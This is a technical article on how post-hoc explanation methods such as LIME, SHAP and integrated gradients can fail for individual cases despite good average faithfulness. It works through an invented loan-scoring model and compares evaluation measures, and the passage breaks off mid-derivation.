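# Worst-case failures of post-hoc explanation methods for machine learning models

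## What an explainer does and why its average score can mislead

Post-hoc explanation methods, or explainers, describe why a trained machine learning model gave a particular output, without changing the model. A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network can run an explainer on a refused application to get a short list of the features that lowered its score. The best-known explainers date from 2013 to 2017, when researchers wanted to keep the accuracy of complex models and still be able to explain the results to the people being scored. Even a small network is hard to understand from its weights. One described by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* uses 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three features.

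An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents the model's behaviour for a given input. Developers often judge an explainer by its average faithfulness over many test cases. The average can be good even when a few explanations are badly wrong, and a person who receives one of those has no easy way to tell.

### One model and one applicant

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features and returns a score. Take an invented lender whose model has two features, income $i$ in tens of thousands of pounds and length of credit history $h$ in years:

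$$f(i,h) = 0.2 + 0.1 \times \min(i,h)$$

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.65. One applicant earns £30,000 and has nine years of credit history, so $i=3$ and $h=9$. The smaller number is 3, so the score is 0.50 and the lender refuses the loan.

This rule is cruder than any a real lender would use, but as in real models, the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. Because the formula is known, anyone can check an explanation against it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same kind of rule with smaller numbers to compare two explainers.

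### How the main explainers work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which replaces the model near one input with a simple model that a person can read. LIME first turns the input into a list of components that are either present or absent. It then creates many altered copies by switching off components at random, runs the model on every copy, and weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original, so that closer copies count more. The width $\sigma$ determines how local the explanation is. Finally, LIME fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to the weighted copies, limiting how many features can have non-zero coefficients. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

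For the loan applicant, suppose that switching off a feature means setting it to zero. The model returns 0.50 when both features are present and 0.20 for the other three combinations. If each combination comes up equally often and its weight in the fit halves with each feature removed, the best-fitting linear surrogate gives income and history coefficients of 0.20 each. It scores the applicant at 0.47 instead of 0.50. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, also found in their benchmarks that LIME's surrogate systematically fails to reproduce the model's output at the input being explained. They were comparing LIME with their own method, which forces the two to match. Ribeiro and his co-authors had acknowledged the underlying difficulty from the start. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist,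 so they suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

SHAP divides up the score differently. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it splits a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's expected output before any of the applicant's features are in place. It adds the features one at a time and records how far each of them moves the prediction. Since that movement depends on which features are already in, SHAP averages it over every possible order. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, $S$ for a subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ for the prediction with only the features in $S$ in place. The credit for feature $i$ is then

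$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the feature's marginal effect, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before that feature.

Two features can be added in only two orders. The applicant starts from zero income and zero history, where the score is 0.20. Adding income first changes nothing, because the smaller number is still zero, and adding history then raises the score by 0.30. In the reverse order, income gets the whole 0.30. Each feature's average credit is therefore 0.15, and the two credits sum to the gap between 0.20 and 0.50. Lundberg and Lee call this summing property local accuracy. They proved that among methods that explain an output by adding up feature credits, only Shapley values combine it with two other conditions: a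 missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values under one particular weighting. In the loan case, that weighting forces the surrogate through both the applicant and the starting point, and the two coefficients change from 0.20 to 0.15.

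Someone still has to define what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists the usual options. The explainer can fill in the missing value from a fixed reference input (the input it compares the case against), average over values from other people, or average only over people who resemble the applicant on the features already in place. The last two agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, and income and credit history probably are not.

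The gradient method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates an image classifier near one image with a linear function, whose coefficients are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each pixel's derivative, or the largest absolute value across the colour channels if the image is in colour. For the loan applicant, the derivative is 0.1 per £10,000 of income and zero per year of credit history. These values are correct for small changes, but the zero derivative does not reflect that erasing the applicant's credit history would cut the score from 0.50 to 0.20.

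Sundararajan and his co-authors designed integrated gradients to deal with such flat regions. The method walks in a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The results always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. If the walk starts from zero income and zero history, income is the smaller number at every point, so it receives the whole 0.30 and history receives nothing. If the walk starts instead from a person with the same £30,000 income and no credit history, an equally correct calculation gives history the whole 0.30.

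The case for integrated gradients rests partly on axioms, conditions that any reasonable division of credit ought to meet. The original claims were that only this method meets them, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of axioms under which it is the unique method within a class. These results show what the method computes, but not whether the applicant needed that quantity. On the minimum rule, Sundararajan and his co-authors thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their all-or-nothing split to the even Shapley split.

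A counterfactual explanation has no credits to divide. It gives a changed version of the input for which the model would have returned a different result. For the refused applicant the obvious one is an income of £45,000, which brings the score to exactly 0.65 (Wachter and her co-authors open with the same pair of incomes). To find counterfactuals automatically, they hold the model fixed and search for an input $x'$ that solves

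$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired score, $d$ measures distance from the real input, and the search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. They suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the population. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

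The counterfactual a search returns depends heavily on how it measures distance from the original input. In the law school data used by Wachter and colleagues, one student had a grade average of 3.7, an entrance exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. They searched for changes that would have lowered the prediction to the average. With race fixed at a valid value and plain squared distance, the search returned an impossible grade average of −1.6. After rescaling each feature by its spread, it returned a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. Both results are true of the network. A counterfactual is easy to verify, since anyone with access to the model can run it on the changed input, but it describes only some of what the prediction depends on. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part.

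### Model error, explanation error and reader error

According to Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, an explanation helps only if the model predicts accurately, the explainer describes the model faithfully in terms that meet the user's needs, and the user understands the result. Any combination of these conditions can fail.

A faithful explanation is often most useful when the model is bad. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25.

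The opposite case, a sound model with an unfaithful explanation, is harder to spot. When an explanation looks odd, the model may be odd, or the explainer may have misdescribed it. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no empirical test they could think of separated these two possibilities from a third, that the test itself had produced data unlike any the model saw in training, so they turned to axioms. There is also no settled definition of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats it as an incompletely specified relation between model and explanation, which each measure specifies differently.

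A written explanation can be wrong even when the numbers behind it are correct. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined language models that turn SHAP values into prose. In a German credit data set, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour according to SHAP, but the generated text often reported it as a mark against them. The paper calls this error a "plausible falsehood", and because it sounds right, a lay reader would have no reason to question it. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites earlier experiments in which users trusted a model more when it came with an explanation, even a wrong one, and concludes that adopting current explainers may be worse than doing without them. That conclusion goes further than the experiments support, since explanations made people more careful in the wolf study, but it is a fair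 warning against treating trust as a sign of faithfulness.

Bove and her co-authors want developers to check faithfulness first, because the check doesn't require users. They also count gradient methods as faithful by design, because a closed formula always computes what it defines. The loan example suggests some caution about this claim. The zero derivative for credit history is correct, but an applicant would be wrong to conclude from it that credit history played no part in the score.

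### Two explainers and one hundred applicants

Suppose the lender tests two explainers on the same 100 applicants. For each applicant, it measures the explainer's error, which is the gap between the model's score and the score the explanation implies. Explainer A has an error of 0.01 for 95 applicants and 0.60 for the other five. Explainer B has an error of 0.05 for every applicant.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
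|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.0395 | 0.05 |
| Error for the median person | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average error among the worst 5% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Largest error | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A has a lower error than B on average and for the median person. Its average would still be lower if it explained six people badly instead of five, but not if it explained seven badly. But an error of 0.60 is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and far larger than any of B's errors. The model could have given somebody 0.20 while the explanation fits a score of 0.80, well above the lender's cut-off.

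Whether B is therefore the better choice depends on how much error an explanation can have before it misleads. If any error under 0.10 is harmless, A fails five people and B fails nobody. If the applicants need accuracy to within 0.02, A still fails five, but B fails all 100. B's smaller worst-case error doesn't automatically make it the better choice, but the average alone would not show how many people each explainer fails.

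Published averages don't show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few explanations. To test LIME's faithfulness, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained classifiers that use at most ten words for any one product review, so that the correct explanation was known in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average across the 400 test reviews in each data set. An average of exactly 90% could mean that every explanation missed a tenth of the words, or that 40 explanations missed all of them and 360 were perfect. The second pattern is unlikely, but the average cannot rule it out. An average also depends on the data as much as on the explainer. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each had a 6% violation rate on a faithfulness check for California house prices, but for wine quality the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME.

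The average is a reasonable guide for a developer who is debugging a model, because the developer reads many explanations and one bad one in twenty only wastes a little time. An applicant gets just one explanation. Wachter and colleagues list three things a person might want from it: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change. All three depend on that one explanation being right. If the applicant with £30,000 and nine years of history is advised to build up a longer credit history and waits three years, the score will still be 0.50, even if the other 95 applicants received excellent advice.

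An applicant who does not yet know which explanation they will get has a decent reason to prefer A, which has the lower expected error, if harm grows in proportion to error and the five bad cases fall at random. Neither assumption is safe. A small error may leave the advice unchanged while a large one reverses it, in which case sixty errors of 0.01 do less harm than a single error of 0.60. Bad explanations may well also fall on the same kind of person each time, and that person never benefits from the low average.

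### What "worst case" can mean

The phrase has several meanings in the research on explainers, and a method can do well under one and badly under another.

The simplest worst-case measure is the largest error among the applicants the lender tested, which is 0.60 for explainer A. It covers only the people in that sample.

A regulator might care more about the worst subgroup. Suppose ten of the 100 applicants are self-employed and all five of A's failures are among them. Without any change in individual errors, the average error is 0.305 for the self-employed and 0.01 for everyone else. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* reports a real pattern of this sort from a Saudi personnel data set. Having one to five years of work experience was favourable in every instance, but GPT-4o mini, a small language model, described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases. The paper reports 19 disparities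 between social groups, but none appeared in the two strongest models for which it gives this comparison, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the tool.

The worst nearby input is found by searching all the slightly different applications that one person could have submitted. For somebody with an income of £30,000 and 3.1 years of credit history, the gradient gives all the weight to income. If the history is 2.9 years instead, the score barely moves, from 0.50 to 0.49, but the gradient gives all the weight to history. Both explanations are faithful, because the model really does switch between the two at that point. In other cases the model is smooth and the explainer's random sampling causes the jump. Bove and colleagues make the same distinction, which matters for deciding whether the model or the explainer is at fault. The search can turn up applications that no real person ever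 filed, which a test on a sample of people would never include.

Another kind of worst case is the worst choice among the available explanations. For the refused applicant, LIME gave 0.20 to each feature, SHAP gave 0.15 to each, and integrated gradients gave 0.30 to either income or credit history, depending on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks that also found disagreement. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ranking of features. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing income could choose the reference input that attributes everything to credit history, and every number it published would be correct. Testing only the explanation the lender chose to show would not reveal this, so the test has to cover the others it could have shown.

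## Deciding what counts as a failed explanation

The comparison of explainers A and B used only one definition of error, the gap between the model's score and the score the explanation implies. The same explanation can be right under one definition and wrong under another. For the refused applicant with £30,000 and nine years of credit history, SHAP attributed 0.15 to income and 0.15 to history. One reader might conclude that the two features together account for the rise from 0.20 to 0.50, which is true. Another might conclude that the score would drop by 0.15 without the income, which is false because it would drop by 0.30. A more cautious reader might conclude only that both features matter, which is true.

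So the same two numbers are right or wrong depending on what the reader may conclude from them. That conclusion is the explanation's claim. A tester can judge whether an explanation has failed only after specifying its claim.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Three common measures of faithfulness each assume a different claim. Below, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output being explained, and a higher score means more support for that output.

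Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes an attribution as a forecast of what happens when the input changes. The tester alters some features, works out the change in score that the attribution predicts, and compares it with the actual change:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of credits, $I$ is the alteration, and the average is over the alterations the tester chooses. If each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of the credits of the removed features. Lower infidelity is better.

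Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced the other two measures in 2020 for text classifiers. An explanation of a text classifier is often a rationale, a set $R$ of words that supposedly mattered, with no numbers attached. The tester either keeps only the rationale or deletes it:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x)-s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$x^{R}$ keeps only the features in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps all the others. A low sufficiency value is good, despite the measure's name, because it means the score stays nearly the same when only the rationale remains. For comprehensiveness, a high value is good. To apply either measure to an attribution, testers usually take the few features with the highest credits as the rationale.

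Suppose an explanation of the applicant's score of 0.50 names only income. Erasing the income and keeping the credit history lowers the score by 0.30, to 0.20, which is the best possible comprehensiveness. Erasing the credit history and keeping the income lowers the score by the same amount, which is the worst possible sufficiency. Both results are correct, because the applicant needs the income to reach 0.50 but the income alone is not enough. If the lender used the larger of $i$ and $h$ instead of the smaller, and the applicant had $i=3$ and $h=3$, the same explanation would have the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency.

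### How a change of measure can reverse a ranking

Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. They compare three attributions and use each one's top two features as its rationale.

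| Credits for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is better on one measure. The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet features 1 and 2 alone keep only one of the 20 points. Feature 1 adds a lot when the other three are present and very little when only feature 2 is. The model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof establishes that reversals can happen with an ordinary-looking model, but not how often they happen in practice.

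### Comparisons, scoring and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices that a tester makes, often without noticing. The tester chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to score the model's response to each one, and how to combine the scores into a single number. They write this as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

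where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the scoring rule and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. They then rebuild eight published measures in this form, and each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

The loan example shows how much the comparisons matter. It has two features, so there are three possible removals: income, history, or both. Each removal lowers the score by 0.30. The table gives the squared forecasting error of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, and a fourth attribution that credits each feature with the drop caused by removing it alone.

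| Credits for income and history | Average over single removals | Removing both | Average over all three | Largest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: 0.20, 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| SHAP: 0.15, 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0150 | 0.0225 |
| Integrated gradients from zero: 0.30, 0 | 0.0450 | 0 | 0.0300 | 0.0900 |
| Own removal effect: 0.30, 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0300 | 0.0900 |

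Testers who all use infidelity can pick different attributions, depending on which features they remove. One who removes a single feature at a time would pick the fourth attribution, one who always removes both would pick either SHAP or integrated gradients, and one who averages over all possible removals would pick LIME.

Scoring rules differ in less obvious ways, such as whether the direction of a change matters. Under comprehensiveness, an explanation earns credit only if deleting the features it names lowers the model's score. Under prediction gap on important features, it earns credit for any change, up or down. A deletion that raises the score therefore counts against the explanation under comprehensiveness but in its favour under prediction gap.

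Seven of the eight measures aggregate by taking a mean. The eighth, faithfulness correlation, measures the correlation between the credits of randomly chosen groups of features and the drops in score when those groups are removed. Because correlation ignores scale, an attribution with every credit ten times too large would do as well as the correct one.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that better estimates would not remove most of the disagreement between measures, because each measure defines faithfulness differently. They would decide what counts as faithful case by case, based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, and they try this out on a US bank's method for writing credit notices. Their argument is persuasive for tests that run the model on altered inputs. But their framework includes only tests of this kind, which is partly why they find a common standard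 behind all eight measures. A researcher who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would disagree with them fundamentally.

### Replacing the mean with a maximum or a quantile

The framework does not require individual scores to be combined by taking their mean. Its main condition is that a better result on one comparison must never make the total worse, and both the largest error and a quantile of the errors meet it. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of aggregation in their credit study to future work.

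In their own example, the second and third attributions have squared errors of 100, 1, 1, 0 and 100, 4, 4, 4 on single removals. The means are 25.5 and 28, so the second attribution is slightly better on average. The maximum is 100 for both, because both give feature 1 a credit of 2 when removing it causes a 12-point drop. A tester who cares about the worst mistake would call it a tie. The medians are 1 and 4, which don't reflect the large error both attributions make on the most important feature.

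Using a maximum also means the comparisons must be chosen more carefully. A tester computing a mean can limit the effect of a far-fetched comparison by giving it a small weight, but a maximum ignores weights, so a single application that nobody would ever submit can determine the result. Adding comparisons can raise the maximum but never lower it, and a tester who samples them may miss the worst one. A quantile is less sensitive to odd cases, but the 95th percentile of error is the same whether the remaining 5% are slightly worse or disastrous. The tail error, which is the average over that worst 5%, captures the difference.

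Replacing the average with the worst case doesn't work for some measures. The area over the perturbation curve, a measure for image explanations, removes regions of an image in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the drop in the model's score over all steps. This includes step zero, before any removal, where the drop is always zero. If a tester kept only the step with the smallest drop, no explanation could score above zero, and every explanation would tie on a model whose score never rises when regions are removed. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with a fixed rationale, each use a single comparison per explanation, so the mean and the maximum are the same.

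The result also depends on when the tester takes the maximum. A tester first aggregates over comparisons for each person and then over people. Suppose one person's explanation is off by 0.60 on one comparison out of 1,000 and exact on the rest. That person's mean error is 0.0006, and taking the maximum over people afterwards will not recover the 0.60 error.

### Faithful on average and wrong for matching cases

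People who read a short explanation tend to apply it to cases like their own. An applicant who learns that the decision rested on a high income and a low debt ratio will expect others with both to get the same answer. A surrogate's fidelity error averages over a neighbourhood of altered applications, many of which lack the high income or the low debt ratio, so it does not test this expectation directly.

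Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) separately measure how often a reader would be wrong to expect the same decision for everyone who meets an explanation's conditions, and call this relevance error. In their example, a model approves an applicant, and the explanation consists of two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. If the model would refuse 2% of the people who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

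For a linear surrogate with weights $w$, they code every feature as −1 or +1 and scale the model's output to lie between −1 and 1. The two errors are then

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\tfrac14\big(w\cdot z - f(z)\big)^2\Big], \qquad R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\tfrac14\big(f(z)-f(x)\big)^2 \,\Big|\, w\cdot z = w\cdot x\Big]$$

$F$ is the fidelity error and $R$ is the relevance error. The factor of a quarter makes the loss 1 when a classifier gives the opposite label. In $R$, the surrogate only selects the matching cases, and $R$ then depends only on the model's output for those cases. A case matches if its weighted sum is the same, so a copy in which two named features change also matches if the changes cancel in the sum.

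The altered copies $z$ come from flipping each feature independently with probability $e^{-\sigma}/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. A larger $\sigma$ keeps the copies closer to the original. At $\sigma=1$, about 27% of the features flip.

The two errors are linked if the surrogate reproduces the model's output at the explained case, $w\cdot x = f(x)$. Koriche and colleagues call this the anchoring condition. Suppose the surrogate uses at most $k$ features. A copy in which none of them flips is certain to match, and this happens with probability at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, so at least that share of the copies match. On a matching copy the surrogate's output is $w\cdot x$, which by anchoring equals $f(x)$. Its error there is therefore exactly the distance between the model's output and $f(x)$. The fidelity error includes these copies along with all the others, so it must be at least the matching share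 times the relevance error. Rearranging gives

$$R(w) \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F(w)$$

For $k=5$ and $\sigma=1$, the factor is about 4.79, and at least 21% of copies match. A fidelity error of 0.02 then allows a relevance error of up to about 0.096. The error reaches this bound if the surrogate makes all its errors on the matching copies and none on the other 79%. For a classifier, nearly one in ten matching cases could then get the opposite decision. For a continuous score, 0.096 understates the typical gap, which is 0.62 on a scale two units wide after multiplying by four and taking the square root. The same calculation gives 0.28 for the surrogate over the whole neighbourhood. The factor drops to about 1.9 at $\sigma=2$. With ten features at $\sigma=1$, it is about 23, so the guarantee is very weak.

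A low fidelity error limits the relevance error of an anchored surrogate, but a surrogate can have a low relevance error and still fit badly elsewhere. A tester who judges by fidelity alone will therefore reject some explanations that would have helped the reader.

Koriche and colleagues built two explainers that enforce anchoring and a strict limit on the number of features, one with an exact solver and one with a fast approximation. They compared both with LIME and with MAPLE, which fits a linear model weighted towards the cases that a random forest groups with the explained one. They trained a neural network on each of 16 public data sets, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with continuous ones, and explained ten cases per data set. Each of the 160 tasks used $k=5$, $\sigma=1$ and 5,000 altered copies.

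LIME violated the anchoring condition in all 160 tasks. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, its surrogate's output at the explained case differed from the model's by more than 1, which is half the distance between the two labels. MAPLE violated the condition in 84% of tasks and often used far more than five features, so the researchers left it out of the relevance comparison.

LIME looked good on fidelity. On COMPAS, a set of US defendants' records used to predict reoffending, its fidelity error was 0.094, compared with 0.104 for the exact solver, but its relevance error was 0.137, compared with 0.070. LIME had a higher relevance error than the solver on 15 of the 16 data sets and tied on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. The largest ratio was on a credit approval data set, where the errors were 0.043 and 0.007. The relevance error of the two anchored explainers never exceeded 1.95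 times their fidelity error, well below the theoretical bound of 4.79. LIME's relevance error reached 5.22 times its fidelity error on a cancer drug data set, which is possible because the bound doesn't cover surrogates without anchoring.

The pattern is consistent, but the size of each gap is uncertain because each data set has only ten cases and the spread is large (LIME's COMPAS figure is 0.137 with a standard deviation of 0.239). LIME also ran at its default settings, on a measure it was not designed to optimize. Relevance error is an average, so it can hide errors concentrated in one group. If the model refuses 2% of matching applicants, for example, all of those refused could be self-employed.

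The researchers prove that finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks in general, so their methods minimise fidelity instead. Judging a finished explanation is easier. With five features and $\sigma=1$, at least a fifth of random copies match, so a tester can generate copies, keep the matching ones and measure how much the model's output varies among them.

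### Tests on models with known reasons

The measures so far infer the model's reasons from its reactions to altered inputs. Another way to catch a bad explainer is to build a model whose reasons are known in advance. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, did this with models that are sums of separate parts:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j\big(x_{D_j}\big)$$

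Each part $f_j$ depends on its own small set of features $D_j$, and its true contribution is its value. A part may use two features together, while an explainer gives each feature a separate numerical credit. The researchers therefore group parts and credits that share features, and compare the total contribution with the total credit in each group.

One study compared true and reported feature contributions for 2,000 random formulas and for additive models trained on real data. It used cosine distance, which is 0 if the two lists of contributions point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Across seven pairings of model and data set, SHAP's average distance was never above 0.049, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949 and MAPLE's from 0.270 to 0.962. Explainers that predicted the model's output well did not reliably report contributions accurately,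 as the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 in one pairing but 0.20 in another.

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that in high-stakes uses an explainer is only as useful as its worst explanation, so they also looked at the worst one from each method. For a model of Boston house prices, SHAP's worst explanation was fairly close to the truth, while LIME's gave several contributions the wrong sign.

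SHAP's near-perfect scores need careful reading because the test suits it unusually well. When a model is a sum of single-feature parts, Shapley values recover each part's contribution exactly, up to its average. The test does little to assess how a method splits credit between features that act together, which is the harder question. The invented lender's rule is one part that uses both income and credit history, so the test would compare only the total, which is 0.30. SHAP's 0.15 and 0.15 would pass, and so would integrated gradients' 0.30 and 0, though the applicant would learn quite different things from them about the credit history. Carmichael and Scheirer foresaw this problem and report a second score for how closely the groups correspond, which would be 0.5 here instead of 1. They acknowledge that the comparison shows nothing of interest when nearly all the features interact, as happens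 in most deep neural networks.

Other researchers build the known reasons into the data instead of the model, but a model trained on that data may not use those reasons. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes data in which the outcome depends only on features A and B, while C and D are correlated with them. A model trained on the data may rely on C and D and still be accurate, and an explainer that correctly names C and D would then fail the test. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues generate data in well-separated clusters with independent features, and prove that any accurate model trained on such data must use the intended features. However, real applicants' incomes, debts and credit histories are not independent, so the test leaves out the correlations that make explanation difficult in real data.

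Passing any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that an explainer is faithful to a lender's own model. Carmichael and Scheirer agree that passing cannot prove an explainer faithful for all models, but they say that one that fails should not reach users. That is sensible when the test model resembles the one in use, but a failure doesn't always carry over to a different model either. On the same set of home-equity credit applications, LIME's distance was 0.949 for one type of additive model and 0.193 for another.

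### Writing the criterion before the test

A developer who has already seen the nine results for the three four-feature attributions can pick a measure that ranks any one of them first. The developer can choose the explainer's settings in the same way. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that practitioners can adjust LIME's neighbourhood width or SHAP's background data until the explanations "look right". Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their choices and the reasons for them. Writing the choices down before anyone runs the explainer is safer still.

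For the invented lender, a first draft might read as follows.

Each refused applicant receives the name of one feature. The claim is that raising this feature to the level of a typical approved applicant, with the rest of the application unchanged, would bring the score to at least 0.65. The typical approved applicant earns £70,000 and has eight years of credit history. An explanation fails if the model returns less than 0.65 for the changed application or if the explainer returns nothing. We will not use the explainer if explanations fail for more than 1% of refused applicants or more than 1% of self-employed refused applicants.

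For the applicant with £30,000 and nine years of history, an explanation that names income passes because changing income raises the score to 0.90, while one that names credit history fails because the score stays at 0.50. But the draft doesn't work for an applicant with £30,000 and three years of history. That applicant can't reach 0.65 by changing either feature alone, so every possible explanation fails. The lender has to let the explainer either name two features or say that no single change is enough. Working through a few invented cases by hand will expose this kind of problem before the real test begins.

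The threshold in this draft needs no separate defence, since 0.65 is the lender's own cut-off and an applicant who acts on a failed explanation gets refused again. An interest rate or a risk score may have no such cut-off, so the tester has to decide how large an error would change what the reader does. For an anchored surrogate, the bound of Koriche and colleagues converts a limit on how many matching cases may get a different decision into a limit on fidelity error. If the lender can accept a different decision for at most 5% of matching applicants, then with five features and $\sigma=1$ a fidelity error of about 0.010 or less guarantees that limit is met. No formula supplies the 1% limit on failed explanations, because it depends on how many misled applicants the lender, or its regulator, is prepared to accept.

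The rule about missing explanations can change how well a method appears to perform. In Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic test, SHAP explained 91% of the models and LIME only 39%. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features grew only because the larger models it could explain were the simpler ones. If the researchers had reported only the average over completed explanations, LIME's score would have benefited from leaving out the models it couldn't explain.

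Running the test sometimes shows that the criterion was poorly defined, and the tester should be free to change it. The tester should record what changed and why, and test the new version on applicants whose results nobody has seen.

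## The inputs on which explainers tend to fail

A tester with a written criterion still has to choose which applicants to try it on. If 1% of explanations fail, a random sample of 100 applicants contains no failures about 37% of the time. A tester who knows why explainers fail can choose applicants whose explanations are more likely to fail.

### Bends in the model and the width of the neighbourhood

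LIME's linear surrogate averages over any bend in the model inside the sampled neighbourhood. For $f(x)=|x|$, the true slope at $x=0.1$ is 1. If the explainer samples evenly between −0.9 and 1.1 and weights the samples equally, the slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of $x$ and $|x|$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is 0.0498/0.3333, or about 0.15. The function has slope −1 over the 45% of samples below zero, which nearly cancels the slope of 1 over the rest. The line also gives an output of 0.505 at $x=0.1$, where the true output is 0.1.

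For samples that reach a distance $w$ on either side of a positive point $c$, with $w$ at least as large as $c$, the slope is

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{c}{w}-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{w}\right)^3$$

At $c=0.1$ the fitted slope is 1 if $w=0.1$, 0.69 if $w=0.2$, 0.30 if $w=0.5$ and 0.15 if $w=1$. These values are for unlimited samples, so drawing more does not help. Checking the quality of the fit does reveal the problem, because at $w=1$ the line accounts for only 8% of the variation in the output.

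A narrow neighbourhood can give wrong predictions for larger changes. Someone using the true local slope would expect the output to fall by 0.5 when $x$ drops from 0.1 to −0.4, but it rises by 0.3. A very narrow fit is also unstable near the bend, because the gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

The width can distort an explanation even when the model has no bends at all. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME returns for a linear model when the data are a table of numbers. In this setting LIME divides each feature into four bins at its quartiles. It samples new cases across all the bins and records, for each feature, only whether the new case falls in the same bin as the applicant. It then fits the surrogate to these yes-or-no values, giving nearby cases more weight. If $a_j$ is the model's true slope for feature $j$, the formula they derive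 for the surrogate's coefficient amounts to

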